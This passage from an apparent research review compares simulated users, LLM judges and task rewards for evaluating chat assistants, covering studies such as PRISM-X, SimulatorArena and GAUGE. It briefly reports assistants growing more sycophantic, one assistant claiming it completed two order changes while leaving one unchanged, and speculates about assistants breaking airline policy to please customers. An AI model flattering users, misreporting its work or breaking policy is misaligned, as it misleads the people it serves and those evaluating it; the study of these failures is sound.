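To check the messages, Ai and colleagues hired professional annotators to write feedback on 200 tasks. Nine other people then compared this feedback with the simulated version. They were evenly split on which sounded more natural, and preferred the simulated feedback overall in 59% of cases. Ai and colleagues conclude that the two are hard to tell apart, but their criterion is easy to meet, because the simulated feedback passes if people find it more human-like than the human feedback or disagree about which is which. A simulated user that is more thorough than any real one could pass.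 The annotators also weren't seeking help for themselves, and they wrote their feedback with the evaluation criteria in mind.

### Latent evaluation states

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to produce both the verdict and the message. Before each message, the simulated user writes a private assessment of the assistant's last response in five fields, called a latent evaluation state.

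The example in the table comes from the prompt used to create training data. A user asks for a script that uses awk, and the assistant writes one that uses grep instead. The user replies "ok that works" and asks how to run it every day.

| Field | What it can contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal thought | A first-person assessment, limited to what a user could notice | "It ignored my instruction to use awk and just used grep instead." |
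| Instruction followed | Yes, no or partially | Partially |
| Rating | 1 (bad) to 5 (perfect) | 3 |
| Reaction | Critique, praise or neutral | Neutral |
| Feedback | The subject of any critique or praise, in two to five words | None |

The rating records the user's private judgment of the response, and the reaction records how the user acts on that judgment in their message. Here the user has noticed a fault but doesn't mention it.

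Let $c_t$ be the conversation up to the assistant's latest response, $z_{t+1}$ the private state and $u_{t+1}$ the user's next message. The model splits the probability of state and message into two factors:

$$P(z_{t+1}, u_{t+1} \mid c_t) = P(z_{t+1} \mid c_t)\, P(u_{t+1} \mid z_{t+1}, c_t)$$

It first writes the state based on the conversation, then the message based on both. The state has its own factorisation, with one factor for each of the five fields:

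$$P(z_{t+1} \mid c_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{5} P(z^k_{t+1} \mid c_t, z^{<k}_{t+1})$$

Here $z^{<k}$ stands for the fields already written, so the rating can depend on the thought, and the message can depend on the rating. If the state contains a low rating and a neutral reaction, the model can write a message that doesn't mention the problem.

### Where the private verdicts come from

Naous and colleagues selected 135,901 real English conversations from WildChat. Nobody had asked the users what they thought of the answers, so Gemini 3.1 Pro read each conversation, including the user's next message, and inferred what the user had been thinking just before writing it. This produced 238,636 inferred mental states, and the simulated users learned to write one before each message.

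Gemini labelled 14.15% of these turns as critique and 1.26% as praise. In the remaining 84.59%, users asked a follow-up question, changed the subject or otherwise continued the conversation. The critique figure covers only explicit complaints, and a broader definition can give a much higher figure. Naous and colleagues cite an analysis of real sessions with coding assistants in which users pushed back 44% of the time, counting interruptions and corrections. Coding sessions may also provoke more objections than other conversations.

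Gemini inferred the thoughts from the text, so a simulated user trained on them learns Gemini's inferences about what users think. In an example conversation from the paper, a thought that is supposed to be in the first person begins "The user is reporting a JSON parsing error". An annotator would describe the user's message this way, but the simulated user hadn't written that message yet.

### Complaining when real users complain

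The researchers trained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They compared these with models of the same sizes only prompted to act as users, and with others trained on the same conversations without the private states. Every simulated user received a short summary of the real user's goal.

For the test, the models read 4,000 new conversations and wrote the user's next message at each turn. Gemini then decided whether that message was a complaint. The researchers had deliberately included many conversations with complaints, so critique made up 37% of the turns. These are the $F_1$ scores for complaining at the same turns as the real users, in percent:

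| Model size | Prompted | Trained on messages only | Trained with private states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 57.3 | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| 12 billion | 67.1 | 74.4 | 73.0 |
| 27 billion | 72.4 | 73.8 | 69.9 |

The private states didn't help with this. Models trained on messages alone did better at every size, and the prompted model also did better at 27 billion parameters. Over 92% of the complaints from simulated users with private states came at turns where the real user also complained, but these simulated users complained at only 55% to 60% of the turns where the real user did. Naous and colleagues suggest that writing down thoughts makes a simulated user more cautious about complaining.

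Even these percentages may be too high, because Gemini counted implicit complaints in the simulated messages, such as repeating a request that the assistant had ignored, but counted only explicit complaints in the real messages.

The states made real users' messages easier to predict. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, was 3.1 to 3.7 for the models trained with states, 3.3 to 4.1 for those trained on messages only, and 13 to 17 for the prompted models.

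Naous and colleagues also trained the 12-billion-parameter model on different combinations of fields. Training it on the rating alone raised its $F_1$ score from 73.0 to 76.4 and slightly improved the correlation between its ratings and Gemini's, from 0.426 to 0.447. Training it on all five fields brought the vocabulary and sentence structure of its messages closer to those of real ones. The written thought therefore seems to improve the wording of the message but not the rating, and it may not be the real reason for the rating that follows it.

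### Ratings compared with those of real people

The correlations with Gemini's ratings measure how well a model imitates Gemini. Prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.49, but it had also produced the ratings it was compared with.

A better test uses *SimulatorArena*, where people rated their own conversations with assistants. The simulated users read these conversations and rated every response, and the researchers correlated each conversation's average with the person's single rating. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 models:

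| Model | Prompted | Trained with private states | Statistically significant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.244 | 0.384 | Yes |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.295 | 0.401 | Yes |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.343 | 0.383 | No |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.253 | 0.392 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.240 | 0.398 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.339 | 0.386 | No |

Training clearly helped the smaller models. But the trained models scored about 0.4 at every size, while the largest prompted model in each family had almost caught up with its trained counterpart. A still larger prompted model might do as well without training, but the comparison doesn't include one.

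For Gemma, the gains came mostly from conversations about writing documents, where the 4-billion-parameter model's correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.27. In maths tutoring, none of the Gemma models improved significantly, and the largest did slightly worse after training. This may be because a wrong or confusing explanation is easier to recognise without knowing the person, whereas satisfaction with a document depends more on taste.

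A correlation of 0.4 is too low for the rating of a single conversation to be reliable. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because people often give different ratings to the same assistant on the same topic. Averaging the turns may also lower the correlation, for example if people's final ratings depend mostly on how the conversation ended.

### Using the ratings to train an assistant

A simulated user that rates each response can also provide the reward for training an assistant, so a separate judge, which is usually required, isn't needed. Naous and colleagues tested this with a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For each starting request, the assistant held eight three-turn conversations with the simulated user. The training method, GRPO, made responses more likely if they came from conversations with above-average ratings and less likely if the ratings were below average. The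 ratings came from either the simulated user or an external judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

The researchers then gave the trained assistants 1,024 tasks from WildBench, a benchmark based on WildChat, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each response against a list of 10 to 12 requirements. The simulated users all had 4 billion parameters:

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met (%) | Training compute (10¹⁹ operations) |
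|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 28.78 ± 0.17 | – |
| Prompted | Judge | 39.79 ± 0.70 | 5.26 |
| Prompted | Its own ratings | 40.52 ± 0.24 | 2.10 |
| Trained on messages only | Judge | 40.59 ± 0.19 | 5.29 |
| Trained with private states | Judge | 41.08 ± 0.97 | 5.48 |
| Trained with private states | Its own ratings | 41.44 ± 0.63 | 2.45 |

The assistant trained on the simulated user's own ratings met 41.44% of the requirements, compared with 41.08% for the one trained on the judge's. This gap is well within the reported spread, so the experiment doesn't show that either reward is better. The spread also covers only three rounds of answers from each finished assistant, and repeating the training could change the results more.

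The saving in compute is much clearer, since training without the judge took 45% as many operations as training with it. A smaller judge would also have saved compute, but with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the assistant met only 34.82% of the requirements.

The prompted simulated user's ratings worked nearly as well as the trained one's, although they correlated less with real people's ratings (0.244 versus 0.384). This may be because random errors in the ratings largely cancel out over thousands of conversations, or because the checklists reward general competence, which even a crude rating can detect. In either case, a good result on this test is weak evidence that the ratings reflect what users think.

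Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the labels that the simulated users learned from, classified their reactions and graded the finished assistants. Any preference peculiar to Gemini could therefore have affected both the training and the scores. The comparison with real people's ratings is the strongest evidence because Gemini didn't supply the standard. It supports the modest conclusion that private states make small models better at estimating how satisfied people are.

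### Silence and polite acceptance

When a user doesn't comment on a response, the assistant learns very little about it. *MemoryBench* contains an explicit model of this for the buttons under a chatbot's answer. The probability that the simulated user clicks "like" increases with the satisfaction score $S$:

$$P(\text{like} \mid S) = \frac{c}{1+e^{-1.5(S-7.5)}}$$

Ai and colleagues chose the constant $c$ to match studies in which about 6.5% of users gave such feedback, 86% of it positive. A similar curve, falling instead of rising, gives the probability of a dislike:

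| Satisfaction score | Like | Dislike | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 97.7% |
| 9 | 7.7% | 0.02% | 92.2% |

In *MemoryBench*, 5.9% of responses have a score of 4 or lower. Under these probabilities, that share is 83% among responses with a dislike and 5.5% among responses with no click. A dislike is strong evidence of a bad response, but the lack of a click hardly changes the odds. The shape of the curves is an assumption, but the lack of a click can't be very informative as long as most satisfied users and most dissatisfied users click nothing.

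The user's next message is usually more informative. In one of Naous and colleagues' examples, an assistant refuses to help edit a file for a download manager, and the user then asks how to change their IP address. The question contains no complaint, but it suggests the user is looking for a way around the refusal. Without the refusal as context, it would look like an ordinary new question.

In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) use such reactions to evaluate chatbots that play fictional characters. They trained five simulated users, each on one person's chats. A judge reads the chatbot's response and the simulated user's next move, which might be to continue, correct the chatbot, repeat a request, change direction or leave. The judge, rather than the simulated user, then estimates satisfaction from 1 to 5 using a rubric made for that person. On held-out real sessions,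 these personal rubrics ranked responses by satisfaction more accurately on average than a general one did.

The rubrics include what a reaction means for the particular user, since one user may change direction out of boredom and another because they are enjoying the story. Leaving is also ambiguous. The simulated users learned this behavior from conversations that had ended naturally, so an exit may only mean that the user had finished.

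Polite acceptance can mislead more than silence because it looks like approval. In *AGENTHABIT*, the verdict OK means that the work is usable, so a user can give it even when several of their needs are unmet. Counting accepted drafts therefore overstates how well an assistant met its users' preferences.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns users' corrections into rules that a coding assistant follows in later tasks. If the user says "Looks good," the rules stay the same, which is sensible because the comment doesn't specify which part of the work was good. But if the essay user always deletes the lesson without mentioning it, an assistant that learns only from stated corrections will keep writing one.

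A private rating could show the assistant that the lesson was unwanted, provided the rating matches what a real user would have felt. Testing whether it does requires people's opinions of individual responses and the messages they sent next. Zhu and colleagues collected both by having their five volunteers rate their satisfaction during the chats, producing 5,133 rated turns. Such ratings can show how often people carry on politely after a response they disliked, which Gemini had to estimate from the text.

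## Judging a conversation compared with taking part in it

A judge can rate existing conversations, including those of real people, but a tester has to run a new conversation to get a simulated user's verdict. Using a judge is therefore cheaper and easier to repeat. A simulated user is worth the extra trouble if it brings out failures that a judge would never come across, or if it predicts people's opinions better than a judge does.

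| | Judge reading one answer | Judge reading a transcript | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | The request and the answer | The whole conversation, sometimes with a user profile | Its hidden preferences and the conversation so far |
| Does it change the conversation? | No | No | Yes, with every message |
| Failures it can expose | Mistakes, poor writing, ignored instructions | Also contradictions and forgotten requirements, if the conversation contains them | Also failure to ask, to use feedback or to recover from a wrong guess |
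| Repeatability | High, because the text stays the same | High, for the same reason | Lower, because each run produces a new conversation |
| Cost | One short model call per verdict | One longer call, plus the cost of obtaining the conversation | Two or more calls per turn, plus scoring |
| Main sources of error | Position, length and self-preference | The same, plus missing context | Leakage, unrealistic messages, and the errors of whatever does the scoring |

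A judge often scores the simulated conversations too, so its errors add to the simulated user's unless the task allows a verifiable reward.

Missing context can make a transcript judge mark down a good answer. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that use tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. But the judge didn't receive the tool results from earlier requests. If an assistant reused a fact it had looked up two requests before, the judge couldn't tell where the fact came from. Nobody has measured how much of the drop is due to the missing tool results.

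### The same task in one message or several

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave assistants the same tasks in different ways to measure what single-turn tests miss. They split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into small pieces, or shards. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the assistant must work out how long he will take to have 60. The first shard asks only when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight. Later shards supply how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

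Each assistant received the tasks in three formats:

- **Full:** the original instruction in one message.
- **Concatenated:** all the shards in one message, as a list.
- **Sharded:** a conversation in which a simulated user reveals at most one shard per turn.

The concatenated format shows whether the splitting lost any information. In the sharded format, GPT-4o mini plays the user. It has all the shards, picks the one that best fits the conversation and rewords it. Whenever the assistant attempts an answer, the system scores it, usually with a program. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or the shards run out.

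An assistant that has been told the rate and the target, but not about the melting, might answer three hours. The last shard adds the melting, which means Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour and the correct answer is five hours. The assistant then has to discard its earlier answer instead of adjusting it.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average in the sharded format than in the full one. In the concatenated format they were only about 5% lower, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Averaged over all the tasks, the models with the highest single-turn scores generally also did best over several turns, but this didn't hold for every kind of task. These are four of the models on tasks where the assistant writes commands for other software, with the percentage solved:

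| Model | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 96.0 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0 | 97.0 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |

These four models performed about equally on such tasks in a single turn, but when the same information arrived over several turns, Llama solved almost twice as many tasks as Gemini.

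Laban and colleagues found that assistants tend to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on those first attempts. Repeating the information helps only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1% in the sharded format, 76.6% when the user restated everything as a list in a final message, and 90.9% when that list was the only message. The final message contained everything the assistant needed, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the conversation before it.

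### How repeatable a conversation is

Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times in each format. They call an assistant's 90th-percentile score on a task its aptitude, and the distance between its 90th and 10th percentiles its unreliability. With $S$ for the ten scores,

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports that from the full to the sharded format, aptitude fell by 16% on average while unreliability rose by 112%. The paper concludes that models mostly become less reliable rather than less able.

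That conclusion follows partly from how the two measures are defined. Four of the six kinds of task are scored 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an assistant goes from ten successes in ten runs to six on one of these tasks, its aptitude stays at 100 but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Aptitude falls only when fewer than two runs succeed. The figures do show that the models could usually solve a task in at least some of the conversations, but this matters little to a user who has only one.

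Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, makes single answers much more repeatable but not conversations. At the lowest temperature, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 in the full format but stayed at around 30 in the sharded format, even with the simulated user at the lowest temperature too. Small differences in an early message can change everything after it, so a tester needs several conversations per scenario. These can be cheap, since the whole experiment cost about 5,000 dollars for more than 200,000 simulations, or at most 2.5 cents each.

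### How far the result depends on this simulated user

In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the loss appeared even when the user split the task into just two messages, so it doesn't depend on revealing requirements strictly one at a time, which few people do. Laban and colleagues also inspected several hundred conversations and found simulator errors that hurt the assistant in fewer than 2% of them, too few to explain the loss. They think their results understate the problem, because the simulated user always supplies all the information in the end and never wanders off the subject.

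This simulated user would supply the next shard whether the draft was good or bad, though, so a script could have produced much the same conversations. The experiment shows why testers need conversations as well as single answers, but not what a user with opinions adds to them.

### Newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

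Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the original tasks and tested eight models. On average, the models solved 91.7% of the tasks in one message and 55.4% over several turns. The results for four of the newest models, in percent, show how much the loss depends on the task:

| Model | Code | Maths | Commands | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
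| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 87 → 41 | 94 → 43 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 → 99 | 97 → 73 | 98 → 38 | 99 → 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 94 → 38 | 93 → 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 95 → 51 | 94 → 42 |

In coding, the gap has nearly disappeared for three of these models. On the database tasks, five of the eight models, from four different developers, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks, which suggests that something in the test itself limits their scores. One possible cause is that Chen and colleagues score only the last reply, so an assistant that confirms a small detail without repeating the full query may fail.

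They also had the user propose a change and then withdraw it. This cut multi-turn accuracy by a further 8.1 points, often because the assistant used the rejected version. But accuracy also fell by 7.5 points when a single message contained both the proposal and the rejection. Testers can therefore find this weakness without a conversation if they think to include a rejected idea in the request.

The loss is smaller for assistants that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions into clues and tested ten models with seven search methods. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average. The best search method lost the most points but still ranked first, so a single-turn test would have correctly identified it as the best in this case.

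Training can remove much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training raised the sharded accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 44.7% to 71.7%.

### PRISM-X: people and their imitations

Unlike these experiments, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked users what they thought of the assistants, and then had a language model imitate each participant. The study invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. In each of four rounds, a participant talked to four anonymous assistants side by side for at least two minutes, then ranked them. Participants chose the subject in one round, and the others were about personal values, a controversial issue and emotional wellbeing.

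All four assistants were versions of Llama. The first had extra training on the earlier ratings, with a component adapted to each person, and the second had extra training on everyone's ratings pooled together. The third had no extra training, and neither did the fourth, but its prompt included a description of the participant. People ranked them in that order.

GPT-4o then took each participant's place. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, a description of their values and what they had written about how an AI should behave. It did this in two ways:

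- **Sim-Judgement:** GPT-4o read the person's four actual transcripts and ranked the assistants.
- **Sim-Dynamic:** GPT-4o received the same instructions about the subject as the person, held its own conversations with the four assistants and then ranked them.

The comparison covers 1,855 rounds:

| | People | Sim-Judgement | Sim-Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's overall ranking ($r$) | – | 0.99 | 0.98 |
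| First place overall | Personal training | Pooled training | Personal training |
| Agreement with the individual's ranking (Kendall's τ) | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Individual's favourite identified | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Assistant in first position ranked best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Assistant in last position ranked best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

For people, the two agreement figures measure how consistent each person's own judgments are. Participants also rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and Kirk and colleagues checked whether each participant's ratings put the assistants in the same order as their ranking.

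### A good overall ranking from poor individual ones

The correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 rest on only four assistants, so they are less impressive than they look. To get a high correlation, GPT-4o mainly had to prefer the two assistants with extra training to the two without. It may have done so because the trained assistants wrote longer answers, which both GPT-4o and the participants tended to favour. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personally trained assistant's odds of coming first in people's rankings fell from 1.7 times the untrained assistant's to 1.2 times.

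Sim-Dynamic got the top two assistants in the right order and Sim-Judgement reversed them. This is weak evidence for Sim-Dynamic because people barely distinguished the two. The model fitted to people's rankings gives the personally trained assistant a 51% chance of beating the other, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

Sim-Judgement was clearly better at predicting individual people's preferences. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.22 means that GPT-4o put about 61% of pairs in the same order as the person, and 0.11 means about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. A company could have used either method here to find out which assistant most people prefer, but not to decide which one to offer a particular person.

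Position bias contributes to the poor individual rankings. In Sim-Dynamic, the first assistant in the prompt was six times as likely as the last to be ranked highest, although GPT-4o was told to ignore the order. Because the order was random, the bias hardly affects the overall ranking, but in any one round it can easily outweigh the person's taste.

### Different people, different conversations

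The simulated participants also chose different topics, favouring general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real participants raised events after GPT-4o's training data ended or certain politically sensitive subjects, including abortion and Israel–Palestine. The simulated participants resembled one another far more than the real ones did, especially on emotional wellbeing. A tester who relied on them would see a narrow range of the problems people bring to an assistant.

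GPT-5.4 scored both sides of the conversations on a scale from 1 to 10. Real users averaged 1.18 for sycophancy (excessive praise of the assistant or agreement with it), and simulated users averaged 3.41. For naturalness, real users averaged 7.28 and simulated users 2.27.

In response, the assistants were themselves 0.41 points more sycophantic with simulated users than with real ones, and they expressed firm opinions more readily. They also tended to become more sycophantic in their next reply after a real user became more sycophantic, but less so after a simulated user did. Someone using these simulated users to find out whether flattery escalates would therefore have concluded that assistants resist it.

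GPT-4o with a written profile is a basic simulated user. Kirk and colleagues point out that more advanced ones exist, so the results don't show the method's limits.

### Why PRISM-X doesn't isolate the effect of taking part

GPT-4o and the person ranked the same four conversations in Sim-Judgement but different ones in Sim-Dynamic, so the difference between the two τ values doesn't establish that taking part makes a model worse at predicting a person's opinion. If an assistant gave the person a poor answer about immigration and the simulated user a good one about remote work, the two rankings should differ, even if GPT-4o could predict the person's taste perfectly.

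Sim-Judgement also had the advantage of using the real transcripts, which contain the person's own reactions, such as a complaint or an enthusiastic follow-up question. These reactions can reveal which assistant the person liked.

Kirk and colleagues ran a third condition in which the simulated user started with the person's actual opening message. Agreement stayed at about 0.1, so a shared opening isn't enough to produce strong agreement. The conversations could still diverge from the second message on.

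The self-consistency figure of 0.57 comes from people who assessed the same conversations twice, so it isn't a fair ceiling for Sim-Dynamic either. The same person might well rank the four assistants differently after a second set of conversations, but nobody measured how differently.

A more basic difficulty is that, in Kirk and colleagues' design, taking part could affect GPT-4o's ranking only through the conversations it produced. After holding its conversations, GPT-4o ranked four finished transcripts by the same procedure it used for the real ones. A fresh copy of GPT-4o with the same profile and transcripts would have had the same information.

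### An experiment that would isolate it

To separate the two effects, a tester would have to hold the transcripts fixed and give the participant something that a reader lacks. Private notes would do, like the assessments that some simulated users write after each response:

1. A simulated user with one person's profile talks to four assistants. After each reply it writes a private note on what it thinks and why it is sending its next message. It then ranks the assistants, with its notes in the prompt.
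2. A fresh copy of the same model, with the same profile, reads those transcripts one reply at a time and writes its own notes. It then ranks the assistants, which appear in the same order.
3. The person reads the same transcripts and ranks the assistants too.

The tester compares the participant's and the reader's rankings with the person's. Both models have had the same profile, text and chance to take notes, so if the participant agrees with the person more often than the reader does, the difference comes from having taken part. The tester would need many people and several runs of each step, since one ranking of four assistants contains only six pairs.

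A second comparison would measure the effect of using simulated conversations. Each person would also talk to the four assistants and rank them, then read the transcripts some weeks later and rank them again. A fresh copy of the model would rank the same transcripts. If it agreed with the person about as well on their own conversations as on the simulated ones, the simulated conversations would be no harder to judge. The agreement between the person's two rankings would also be a better ceiling than 0.57.

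The first effect may turn out to be tiny. If so, a simulated user would be no better than a judge at forming an opinion, and would be useful only for producing conversations that expose an assistant's weaknesses.

### SimulatorArena: the same rater on real and simulated conversations

*SimulatorArena* comes close to the second comparison. Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate both the 909 real conversations and simulated versions of them, so the rater stayed the same while the conversations changed. They grouped the ratings by assistant and by difficulty of the maths problem or type of document, which gives 27 groups per task. These are the correlations between GPT-4o's ratings and people's ratings of how well the assistant interacted with them:

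| Conversations that GPT-4o rated | Maths tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Simulated, without a user profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simulated, with the best profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Replacing real conversations with simulated ones lowered the correlation in both tasks, and using profiles recovered much of the loss. Real transcripts still worked better, particularly for documents. As in PRISM-X, part of their advantage may be that they include people's reactions.

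A profile can describe what the person knows or wants, how they write, and how they interact, for example whether they ask for clarification and how they give feedback. The profile with interaction style alone worked best for maths tutoring, while the full profile worked best for documents, probably because the user has to supply more of the content. But as the profiles grew more detailed, the simulated user followed the instructions about interaction style less closely.

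The profiles made the simulated users' messages shorter. Real maths students wrote 15.5 words per message on average. A simulated user that reasoned before writing but had no profile wrote 89.5, and the best profile reduced this to 23.5. A tutor has much less information when a student writes "I don't get it" than when the student sets out their reasoning in full.

The correlations reported with profiles may be higher than a new evaluation would get. GPT-4o extracted each profile from the real conversation that the simulated user was meant to reproduce. People probably ask for more clarification when an assistant explains badly, so a profile that mentions frequent requests for clarification can partly reflect the assistant's performance. Dou and colleagues also picked the best profile for each task from several they had tried on the same data.

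They then used the best simulated users to test 18 assistants, giving each assistant the same set of profiles so that none could benefit from such traces. GPT-5 ranked first overall. But in document writing, 17 of the 18 had average interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10, which is too close for their order to mean much with 51 documents per assistant.

The maths results vary much more. The simulated student reached the correct answer on 90% of 50 problems with GPT-5, 84% with the small model Phi-4 and 48% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had its thinking set to the minimum. A judge that checked whether Gemini could solve the problems might not notice that the student failed to solve about half of them with its help. The human study didn't include Gemini, so it is unknown whether real students would struggle in the same way.

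## User satisfaction and task success

Whether a judge or a simulated user does the scoring, an evaluation usually ends with one number per assistant. That number can measure at least four different things. Suppose the user who wants a personal essay gets a draft of 580 words in a dry tone, but with a lesson at the end:

| Final score | What it measures | Result for this draft |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rating | How content the user is | Low, if the lesson spoils the essay for them |
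| Judge's rating | How well the transcript meets a rubric | High, if the rubric doesn't mention the lesson |
| Share of hidden preferences met | How many of the user's assigned preferences the result satisfies | 2 of 3 |
| Verifiable reward | Whether a program finds the required outcome | 1, if the program checks only the length |

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) describes a τ²-bench conversation in which the scores differ just as sharply. A customer asks how many T-shirt options the shop has and wants all pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple, small, v-neck polyester shirt. The assistant lists the options and reports that it has completed both changes, and the customer ends the conversation. Three human readers rated satisfaction 5.5 out of 7 on average, and a judge that could see the assistant's tool calls rated it 7. The assistant made 12 of the 13 expected tool calls but left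 one of the orders unchanged, so the verifiable reward was 0.

Users can also be satisfied when a task is recorded as a failure. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users asked assistants to carry out tasks in a web browser. One user wanted to hire a freelancer, but asked the assistant to confirm a fixed price before sending anything. The assistant stopped before sending the offer. The user rated this 5 out of 5, but the program that checked the website recorded a failure because there was no offer.

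### What GAUGE compared

*GAUGE* examines a cheap way to choose which version of an assistant to release. Simulated users talk to each version, a judge scores the transcripts, and the version with the higher score is chosen. Bodhwani and colleagues asked whether this method chooses the version that completes more tasks.

They tested 14 models, most of them at two temperatures, which gave 25 configurations and about 3,700 transcripts from τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. Language models then scored the transcripts with two rubrics:

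- The supervisor rubric asks whether the assistant is safe to release. The judge sees the customer's goal and the tool calls, and gives priority to following policy and resolving the task.
- The shopper rubric asks how the conversation felt to an ordinary customer. The model sees only the messages that the customer would see.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 applied the supervisor rubric as judges. Three people also read and rated 150 conversations, imagining themselves as the customer. Their instructions were to rate the feeling of being served, "not the mechanics." They did not know the outcome or see the tool calls, so they could not check whether an order had changed.

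Opus 4.8's ratings correlated with the panel's at 0.85, about as closely as the panel members' ratings correlated with each other. A company that checked this judge only against human satisfaction would have found it excellent.

### Why the base rate matters

The panel gave 40 of the 150 conversations a satisfaction rating of 5 or more. The assistant failed the task in 23 of those 40 (57.5%), almost the same as its failure rate across all 150 conversations (57.3%). A rating of 5 or more therefore didn't help predict whether the assistant had succeeded at the task.

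Judging whether satisfaction is a useful sign of success requires comparing the 57.5% failure rate among satisfying conversations with the failure rate among all conversations. If 90% of all conversations had failed, satisfaction would have been a useful sign, because satisfying conversations would have succeeded more than four times as often as conversations overall (42.5% compared with 10%). The 57.5% also isn't an estimate of how often satisfied customers leave with an unsolved problem, since the researchers chose the mix of conversations.

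With only forty conversations, the result is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 42% to 72%. The correlations across all 150 conversations are stronger evidence. They were −0.15 for satisfaction and between −0.17 and 0.09 for respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return.

The sample is unusual, though, because it appears to come from 12 versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, four of which the researchers had deliberately broken by limiting, for example, the length of replies or the number of steps. The panel gave three of the broken versions average scores of 2.7 to 3.1 out of 7, compared with about 4.2 for the eight working versions. The fourth, which had to stop after six steps, completed no tasks but averaged 4.6, probably because its conversations were pleasant until they ended.

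If the broken versions nearly always failed and mostly got low ratings, satisfaction should have correlated at least slightly with success. It didn't, which suggests that among the working versions, the panel preferred failed conversations to successful ones. Refusals may explain this. *Veritas* (2026) counts 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged, which can happen because the policy forbids what the customer wants. An assistant that breaks the policy to grant a refund fails the task but pleases the customer, who would be disappointed by a correct refusal. Bodhwani and colleagues don't report results for these tasks separately, so this explanation is a guess.

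### Judging with the goal and the tool calls

To measure how well a score separates successes from failures, Bodhwani and colleagues use the AUC, short for "area under the curve". If someone picks one successful and one failed conversation at random, the AUC is the probability that the successful one has the higher score, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{success}} > s_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{success}} = s_{\text{failure}})$$

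Suppose two successful conversations score 6 and 4, and two failed ones score 5 and 3. The successful conversation scores higher in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Source of the rating | Failures among conversations rated 5 or more | Failures among all conversations | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |
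| Shopper rubric | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Supervisor rubric | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |

The first row covers the panel's 150 conversations, and the others cover the 25 configurations. Conversations that the judge accepted under the supervisor rubric failed half as often as the average. The difference was smaller on the panel's conversations, where 30 of the 63 that Opus 4.8 accepted had failed (47.6%, compared with 57.3% overall).

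Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it has. However, their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evidence, because raters consider whether the assistant resolved the task under one rubric and are told to ignore this under the other. Giving the supervisor rubric to a judge that can't see the tool calls would show how much of the improvement comes from the evidence.

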